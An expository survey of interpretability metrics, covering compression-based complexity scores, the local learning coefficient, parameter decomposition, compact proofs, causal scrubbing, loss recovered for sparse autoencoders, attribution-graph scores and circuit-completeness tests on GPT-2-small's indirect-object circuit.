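On addition modulo 31 and two other small tasks, the linear mapping number fell as the networks went from memorizing to generalizing. Its relation to the test loss was nearly linear, while that of the weight norm was more complicated. It also correctly gives a purely linear network a score of 1, whatever the network's norm. But only the first hidden layer gave a useful signal, and an untrained network can also score low because it is close to linear. The score takes a lot of computation for larger problems because of the number of input pairs. With 10,000 inputs there are 50 million pairs, and at the 21 points per line that Liu and colleagues use, the later layers would have to run about a billion times.

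*Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for repeated patterns in the weights. The method sorts each layer's weights by size into four groups with equal numbers of weights, replaces each weight with its group number, and cuts the resulting matrix into 4 × 4 blocks. A table, computed in advance by running huge numbers of tiny programs, assigns low complexity to blocks that many of the programs produce. A block that occurs n times adds its complexity plus log₂ n to the total, so repeats add little beyond the first occurrence.

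They applied this block-decomposition score to a 48-layer transformer with about 1.5 billion weights that learned arithmetic modulo 97. The score stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply as the network began to generalize. Since the four groups always contain equal numbers of weights, uniform shrinkage from weight decay can't cause the drop. The score takes little enough computation to use on large networks, but it lacks an equivalent of DeMoss and colleagues' loss check, so the grouped weights aren't guaranteed to compute the same function. Listing the neurons in a different order would also change the blocks, and therefore the score, without changing what the network does.

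### The local learning coefficient and the compressibility of language models

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be specified. The weight settings near a trained network that raise its loss by at most ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. If a network had two weights and both mattered, the region would be a small ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If only one of them mattered, the region would be a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Halving ε adds λ bits to the code that specifies the weights, so a network with many unimportant directions has a small λ and a short code. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a two-part code exists whose excess length over the ideal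 code grows as λ log n, where n is the number of data points.

They then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a larger estimated coefficient needed finer rounding. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with R² = 0.98 for the models in their main comparison, although the fits leave out some of the saved copies.

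This is strong evidence that the coefficient and compressibility measure nearly the same thing in language models, but the coefficient's exact value is less certain. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates depend on the settings of the estimation procedure and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers. Estimating the coefficient also takes more computation than a rounding test. It requires many noisy training steps around every saved copy of the network to sample the nearby weights, while a rounding test needs one evaluation of the loss for each level of rounding.

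The coefficient rose as the Pythia models trained, so they became harder to compress. The toy networks of DeMoss and colleagues became easier to compress once they began to generalize. A toy network can discard everything else once it has found its one rule, whereas a language model keeps learning new facts and skills that it has to store. Like the weight norm, the coefficient is a total for the whole network, so it can't show whether the solution to any one task is clean or getting messier.

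### A short file without a short explanation

Compressing a network doesn't explain it. A language model stored with 4 bits per weight instead of 16 takes up a quarter of the space but is just as hard to understand.

True Kolmogorov complexity would be even less useful here than compressed file size. Anyone can reproduce a toy network's weights by rerunning its training script with the same random seed, hardware and software. For modular addition, the script needs only a few kilobytes because it can generate its own training examples. The same script, with only the step count changed, is a short program for both the memorizing network at step 1,000 and the generalizing network at step 40,000. Compressed file size distinguishes the two networks because bzip2 can't reduce the weights to the script that produced them.

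A network with a short explanation can still have weights that compress to a large file. Training leaves the addition network's internal vectors in an arbitrary rotation. A compressor has to record that rotation to reproduce the weights, but an explanation of the algorithm can leave it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three ways an explanation can be simple. Parsimony is the number of entities it mentions, conciseness is the number of bits needed to state it, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. The claim that a network consists of one big component is as parsimonious as possible, but specifying the component takes as many bits as specifying the network. To be useful, a division of a network into parts therefore has to limit the size of the parts as well as their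 number.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, based such a division on minimum description length. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components, each a list of the same length. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions:

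- **They sum to the weights.** Adding all the components together gives back the original network, so the method can't replace it with a different one that behaves similarly.
- **Few of them are needed for any one input.** Gradients provide an estimate of how much each component matters for the output. The method then runs the network with only the most important components and penalizes any difference from the original output.
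- **Each one is simple.** A penalty on singular values favours components that involve few layers and have low rank.

The first test used a network that compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, a simple case of superposition. The true mechanisms are the five columns of a 2 × 5 weight matrix. Singular value decomposition can't find them because it splits such a matrix into at most two parts, but Braun and colleagues recovered all five. Their components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. With 40 features and ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996.

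The second network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron took part in several of them. A neuron-by-neuron description of this network would be long and confusing. The method found a component for each function, and switching off half of the components barely affected the output as long as the relevant ones stayed on. A few components also handled part of a second function. These imperfections were more common in a third network, where each computation was spread over two layers.

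The method doesn't scale, because each component contains as many numbers as there are weights to decompose. Braun and colleagues decomposed about 100,000 weights in the second network into 130 components, which makes 13 million numbers. The method also works only in a narrow range of settings and requires a guess at how many components are active at once.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 entries, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A small auxiliary network predicts which subcomponents matter for an input, and training then weakens the others by random amounts to check that they are unimportant. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. Its drawback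 is that someone must then group the subcomponents that belong to the same mechanism.

### From toy networks to language models

The first applications to language models covered only parts of the models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences. It also located subcomponents in GPT-2-small for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

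*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The matrices contain about 28 million of those parameters. The decomposition produced 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needs an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, for each token.

Their main addition is an adversary. Training still weakens the unimportant subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the combination that does the most damage. Without a requirement of this kind, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, each built to give the right output for that example alone. It would reproduce the model perfectly with one component per input, but it would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. This kind of decomposition fails if the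 unused components also have to be harmless in any combination.

How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on what happens to the subcomponents marked as unimportant. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The decomposition has a loss of 2.72 with all the subcomponents on, 2.84 with the unimportant ones weakened at random, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones on, depending on the cutoff.

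Bushnaq and colleagues also compare these seemingly small differences in loss with the original model's progress during training. The important subcomponents alone do only as well as the model did after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition is vulnerable to adversarial search. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, and 40 after 320 steps. Explanations of single inputs can add up to an explanation of the whole model only if the decomposition has some resistance to such searches, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much it needs.

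It is less clear that the decomposition makes the description shorter. Each subcomponent takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 active ones take between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million for the original matrices. The description is shorter for a single token, because the 205 important subcomponents take about 1% to 3% as many numbers as the full matrices. In the two-part code, the decomposition makes the second part short and leaves the first about as long as before. For a human reader, the first part becomes a list of some 10,000 labels, plus an account of how the labelled subcomponents interact.

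Bushnaq and colleagues minimize the description length of the weights in use, but they want a short description of the computation and acknowledge that they know of no general measure for that. Their diagrams of how subcomponents influence each other don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

A competing method has been applied to larger models, but its requirements are weaker. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each component to a feature in the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix, not that of the whole model. The paper compares this method with the one from Bushnaq and colleagues on a single matrix from each of three models. A language model judge saw four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out, a task on which guessing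 scores 0.20.

| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, the older method's components were recognized no better than chance. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and the older one was designed for whole models, so it might do better with more tuning. But its scores on those models stayed near chance even when they used a more favourable definition of when a component is active.

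The test measures only whether components are legible. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the components sum to the weights, and the tests with weakened components, because these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2-small into 442,368 components, which contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices themselves. A legible set of components can help researchers find a particular mechanism, but a set this large is no evidence that the model as a whole has a clean solution.

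### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs test an explanation of a network by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this proof is extremely long. A correct explanation should allow a shorter one.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained from different random seeds. Each network receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are correct 99.92% of the time. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest usually dominates, and the head copies what it attends to into the output.

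The first part of a proof is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular set of weights. The result is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, and the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof. The proof has to set whatever the explanation leaves out to its worst possible value, which is much harsher than an ordinary ablation.

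Running the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix those numbers, so the proof only has to check the simpler ones. Still shorter proofs rely on the finding that a number's share of attention depends almost entirely on its size. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group, or replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation. Gross and colleagues tested 102 such strategies, of which these are typical:

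| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Same, with a cheaper limit on the approximation error | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

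The last column is a measure of how much the explanation leaves open. Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values that someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the explanation is right. For the first row it is simply the number of inputs times the 64 possible outputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding is what makes a proof short. (The operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two, so small differences between rows mean little.)

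For the same networks, shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, partly because the explanation is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues found that networks whose attention scores fit the simple pattern more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length, though the relationship was moderate at best (R² = 0.41 for the strategy that showed it most clearly). The guarantee is therefore a score for the explanation as well as for the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method accounts for both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

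The larger problem is that small errors add up in a proof unless someone can explain why they cancel in the network. Suppose one part of a network adds either +10 or −10 to a score, and another part always adds the opposite. The total is always 0, but a proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for −10 from both, or −20. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this by splitting off the average of a term before looking for its worst case. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table falls to 34.9%.

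One pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times stronger than the next, so approximating the whole table of scores by that pattern causes very little error. But the table is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes many operations. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in a real network.

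This makes compact proofs the hardest of these methods to scale. Exhaustive checking is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Proofs that grow with the square of the vocabulary size instead of the cube would reduce the number of cases from 125 trillion to 2.5 billion, but the published proofs cover only one attention layer, and unexplained errors can combine further with each added layer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This would lose the strict guarantee, but the bounds might remain useful beyond one layer.

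## The share of the loss that an explanation accounts for

A proof has to allow for the worst case. A much easier test is to let only the explained parts of a network do the work and measure how well it performs on average. Researchers usually report the result as the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_explained) / (L_baseline − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact network, L_explained is the loss when only the explained parts carry information, and L_baseline is the loss that counts as explaining nothing. The share is 100% if the explained parts do as well as the whole network and 0% if they do no better than the baseline.

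The choice of baseline can affect the score more than the explanation does. Suppose a network has a loss of 2 and the explained parts alone have a loss of 3. The explanation recovers 90% of the loss with a baseline of 12, but only 50% with a baseline of 4. The formula also works for other quantities, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

### Keeping or removing the key frequencies

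Nanda and colleagues test their explanation of the addition network with two losses. They first write the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, they keep only the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. For the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and use only the training pairs, since those are the only ones the network can have memorized. Removing five frequencies disables the rotation algorithm but hardly affects memorized answers, which are spread over many frequencies.

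Nanda and colleagues used both losses to divide training into three phases. The excluded loss falls during memorization, rises during circuit formation and levels off during cleanup. The restricted loss starts to fall during circuit formation, well before the test loss does.

The finished network gave these results:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
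| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten key directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network has a higher loss than a uniform guess (ln 113 ≈ 4.73), so it must give some wrong answers more probability than a uniform guess would. With uniform guessing as the baseline, this reduced network recovers −11% of the loss.

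On the same scale, the key frequencies alone recover about 100.0000035%. The percentage is useless for comparing good explanations of this network, and the raw losses are much more informative. An explanation with a loss of 0.01, about 40,000 times the network's own, would still recover 99.8%.

The explained parts alone can have a lower loss than the full network because each logit is the sum of the key waves and a small leftover. On some pairs the leftover raises a wrong answer's logit or lowers the right answer's, and deleting it removes this error. The improvement is modest, since widening the gap between the right answer and the wrong answers by 1.2 logits on every pair would reduce the loss by the same factor.

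A share above 100% therefore means that the explained parts do the task better than the whole network. The explanation is still incomplete, because the rest of the network remains unexplained. This gap is harmless in the finished network. During circuit formation, however, the key frequencies alone do increasingly well while the whole network still fails on new pairs. An explanation of the network at that stage could account for far more than 100% of the loss and still miss why the network fails.

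Loss recovered compares the explained parts with the correct answers, not with the network's own outputs, so even the claim that the network always answers correctly and with certainty would score above 100%. The calculation tests the mechanism only if it uses the network's own activations.

### Causal scrubbing

Explanations of most networks are claims about which component computes what. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a way to test such claims by treating an explanation as a list of permitted swaps between activations. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, then its activation for 8 should work as well as its activation for 5 when the two are swapped.

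Suppose a network reads three numbers and has to decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note its correct answer, which is yes.
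2. Pick a random input for which D should have the same value, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. For A, pick another input that matches (1, 9, 2) on A's check. The first number must be 3 or less, so (2, 4, 8) will do. For B, pick one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (7, 5, 0).
4. For C, use any random input.
5. Calculate the output from this mixture of activations and compare it with the correct answer for the reference input.

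Repeating this many times gives an average loss. If the explanation is right, the swaps preserve the information that matters, and the loss stays the same. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so the test is stricter. The procedure visits a component once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case computation grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Chan and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, or properly paired. The transformer is right on 99.99% of random strings. According to the explanation, it makes two checks. The count check tests whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. The nesting check tests whether, reading from the right, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. Two attention heads carry the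 result of the count check to the output, and a third carries the result of the nesting check.

| What the explanation specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads carry the two checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also where the count check comes from | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Also where the nesting check comes from, but not the count check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
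| *For comparison: a constant guess* | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |

The high percentages are hard to interpret. An earlier version of the count check left out the condition about the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%, and only the improvement to 93% showed that something had been missing. The explanation also attributes the count to one head in the first layer, but when the researchers replaced that head's output on the relevant paths with its output for an unrelated string, the share fell only from 88% to 84%.

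In the last row of the table, a program that ignores the string scores better than the complete explanation. The program always gives a 26% probability of "balanced", because about 26% of the strings are balanced. Its loss is 0.573, less than half the complete explanation's 1.22, and it recovers 87% of the loss, compared with 72% for the explanation. Both percentages are high because they are measured from a baseline with a loss of 4.30. The researchers obtained this baseline by shuffling the network's answers among the strings, and since the network is almost always very confident, the shuffled answers are often confidently wrong.

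One of the researchers later acknowledged that the original write-up should have included this comparison, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed network is as confident as the original even when the swaps have made it wrong, and adjusting its confidence would probably bring its loss well below the constant guess's. The accuracies support this, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. But the percentage then depends on both how much the explanation leaves out and how heavily the loss penalizes overconfidence.

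### Induction heads in a small language model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, covers a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "Marie Curie" occurred earlier and "Marie" has just appeared again, they raise the logit of "Curie". In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position the token before it. The induction head then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

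The baseline here is much stricter than for the parentheses. The researchers gave the induction heads an unrelated text and the rest of the model the real one, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help. The standard account recovered 35% of this 0.053 gap. Its three claims each recovered more when tested separately, with 90% for what the heads copy, 79% for what they match against and 51% for what they search with.

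The researchers then added information that the standard account leaves out, such as the two tokens before the current one. Leaving four first-layer heads untouched recovered 91% of the loss, but this explanation doesn't specify what those heads do. A more specific version, in which three of them behave as if they attended only to the current token, recovered 86%.

A different baseline would have hidden these differences. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. With that as the baseline, the standard account would recover 99.7% of the loss, and a model whose induction heads read the wrong text would recover 99.5%.

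### False explanations that pass

Swapping activations can improve some answers and worsen others, and these changes can cancel out in the average. Suppose a program adds up a few digits and a final number, which is either 1 or −1, but mistakenly adds 2 to every total. Its error is always 2. Causal scrubbing can replace the final number at random to test the false explanation that the program ignores it. Half the time the number stays the same, and so does the error. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake, and a quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

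Looking at each example separately would expose this case. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can accept false or incomplete explanations, and they propose a stronger test in which an adversary adds claims to an explanation to make the loss as high as possible. They still prefer the average loss to a comparison of every output, because an exact comparison would penalize an explanation for leaving out noise that doesn't affect the network's average performance. Critics answer that whatever cancels out on one set of inputs may matter on another. In the addition network, for example, the remains of memorization do no harm on the training pairs but ruin the answers on new ones.

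An explanation that counts every activation as important also recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything, because it allows no swaps. The Redwood researchers experimented with penalizing explanations for the number of dimensions they include. The score needs some penalty of this kind to measure cleanness.

A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and suggested judging an explanation by its uses, such as helping someone construct inputs that fool the network. In a later review of *Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on it, still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy.

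The method has rarely been applied to pretrained networks, but the results so far fit this pessimism. Alexandre Variengien applied it to a circuit in GPT-2 that identifies indirect objects, testing only the attention heads and leaving all MLPs intact. Shlegeris called the results mediocre.

### Sparse autoencoders and lost capability

For language models, researchers more often measure how much of the loss is preserved when they rewrite activations as features. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features chosen from thousands or millions. Many features have recognizable triggers, such as a topic or a phrase.

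The usual test runs the model three times on the same text, such as the 1,000 passages of 128 tokens used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first run leaves the model intact, the second replaces the activation vector at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third sets that vector to zero as a baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, defines loss recovered in the same way.

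If the autoencoder works on the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output, setting that vector to zero wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on a late layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

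These two numbers are consistent because a language model's loss falls quickly at the start of training, when the model learns word frequencies and common phrases, and very slowly later. Most of the difference between a weak and a strong model lies in the last few percent of the range. This is why Gao and colleagues proposed the comparison with training compute.

The losses reported in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allow a similar comparison. Replacing activations of Pythia-6.9B with their reconstructions raised its loss from 2.97 to 3.20. The intact Pythia-1.4B, about a fifth of the size, had a loss of 3.19 on the same number of predictions. With the reconstructions, the larger model kept 97% of its improvement over a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens, but did slightly worse than the smaller model. Pythia-6.9B had the largest increase in loss of the nine models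 tested, and the other eight rose by between 0.08 and 0.18.

That study reports the raw increase in loss, which avoids the choice of a baseline and makes specific faults easier to see. When the researchers handled the direction of greatest variance separately and added it back to the reconstruction, the increase shrank by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 11% for every other model. Raw increases are still hard to compare across models, because an increase of 0.1 means a larger drop in capability for a strong model than for a weak one. Converting the increase to equivalent training compute corrects for this, but it requires the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outside researchers often don't have.

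Even with a better baseline, the percentage would be an incomplete measure. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, making it a lookup table like the one Bushnaq and colleagues guard against. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need autoencoders with more features to reach the same reconstruction error. *SAEBench* treats a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, since small improvements in the trade-off don't reliably make autoencoders more useful for interpretability.

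The test also uses the exact value of each feature rather than a human-readable explanation, so the result would be the same even if nobody could describe any of the features. Descriptions introduce further errors. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave the description "the word stop" a high score, although that description also covers every other use of the word. Human-readable descriptions would therefore probably recover much less of the loss than the features do.

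### Replacement and completeness in attribution graphs

An autoencoder at a single layer shows which features are present there, but not how the model computes them. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to show how features are computed. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. It then traces, for one prompt at a time, how strongly the features influence each other and the final logits.

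The transcoder's predictions are never exact, so the graph also contains error nodes, which supply the difference between the real output and the prediction. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt, and a test of loss recovered would always give 100%. Researchers instead measure how much of the influence avoids the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores:

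- **Completeness** is calculated node by node. It is the fraction of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for those that affect the output more. (It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, which concerns whether the circuit contains everything the network uses for a task.)
- **Replacement** is calculated for whole paths. It is the fraction of the influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node.

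The best transcoder in that study had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If every step lost 9.8% of the influence to error nodes, the replacement score would fall below 0.617 after five steps. Quoting only the completeness score would make the graph look much closer to a full explanation than it is.

Both scores also tend to increase with the number of active features. In the same study, another type of transcoder made the least accurate predictions but came second on replacement, because it used 452 active features per token while the best one used 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests the extreme case by using the model's own neurons as the features. With all the neurons included, there is no error and the replacement score is exactly 1.0, which is the same trivial success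 as declaring every activation important in causal scrubbing. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the number of active features. In the practical range of 10 to 100, one family of transcoders scored higher than a selection of the model's own neurons, but another did not.

Both scores also rose with conversation length in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which computed them for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The paper suggests possible reasons, such as longer conversations spreading the computation over more features, but doesn't test them. Until someone does, a higher score on longer text is weak evidence of a better explanation.

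The website Neuronpedia computes its own versions of the scores for a part of the graph that the user selects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses these versions and counts a feature as explained only if its method has sorted that feature into a group. The method first keeps the smallest set of features that carries 95% of the influence, which typically cuts a graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700. The resulting description still has hundreds of parts and covers the model's behaviour on only one prompt.

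## Ablation tests in language models: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Researchers who study circuits more often look for the components of a model that carry out a whole task. They test a proposed circuit by ablating either the circuit or everything outside it.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2-small

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that predict the next word after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. A short procedure can find it by listing the names in the sentence, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

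Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences like this from 15 templates. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output using path patching. This method takes a head's output on a sentence with different names and inserts it into the original run, but only along the route from that head to one chosen destination. If the logit difference falls sharply, the route matters. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which correspond to the steps of the procedure:

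- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Induction heads and previous token heads help detect the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", perhaps to avoid large losses when the model is wrong. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary name movers are missing.

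The explanation covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact when they tested the circuit, although GPT-2-small can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

### Three criteria and two definitions of completeness

Wang and colleagues judge a circuit C by comparing it with the whole model M. They write F(C) for the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and C \ K for the circuit without some set of parts K. Their criteria are:

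- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit, so the circuit and the model react alike when they lose the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is a set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so every part matters in at least some situation.

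Many later studies use a different definition of completeness. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) first put faithfulness on a scale like that of loss recovered:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They then measure completeness as the faithfulness of the rest of the network:

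completeness(C) = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness is 0, because a network with a complete circuit ablated should perform no better than one with everything ablated.

A made-up network with two redundant heads shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and the logit difference is 4 with either or both of them and 0 with neither. A circuit containing only A matches the full network's logit difference of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But removing A lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the network's stays at 4 because B is still there, so the circuit fails completeness under both definitions.

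Adding B to the circuit fixes this. The two-head circuit also shows why the minimality criterion includes the set K. Without K, both heads would appear unnecessary, because removing either one changes nothing while the other is present. Once B is removed as part of K, removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0.

The definition from Marks and colleagues is easier to satisfy. Apart from the scaling, it applies the comparison from Wang and colleagues to only one choice of K, the whole circuit. Suppose A and B both depend on a third head, D, which detects the repeated name. Without D and A, the network scores 0, because B has no signal to work with. The circuit of D and A therefore looks complete, although it leaves out B. Removing only A shows that B is missing, because the circuit's score drops to 0 while the network's stays at 4.

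| Network | Circuit | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness, Marks and colleagues (ideal 0) | Largest gap, Wang and colleagues (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A or B | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, then A or B | D, A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D, then A or B | D, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Backup heads and the limits of the tests

GPT-2-small has this kind of redundancy. The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had started to copy the right name. Wang and colleagues added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of them closely resemble ordinary name movers even before the ablation, while the other four behave differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, which trains a network to work with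 parts missing.

The finished circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads and the negative name movers comes within 0.1 of the model, which makes it more faithful. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or entire groups of heads from both, the model did much better than the simpler circuit, which showed that the simpler circuit was missing something.

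The 26-head circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one. Its heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues also searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time. They found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. On these sets the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one. The sets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no clear interpretation. Every head passed the minimality test, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

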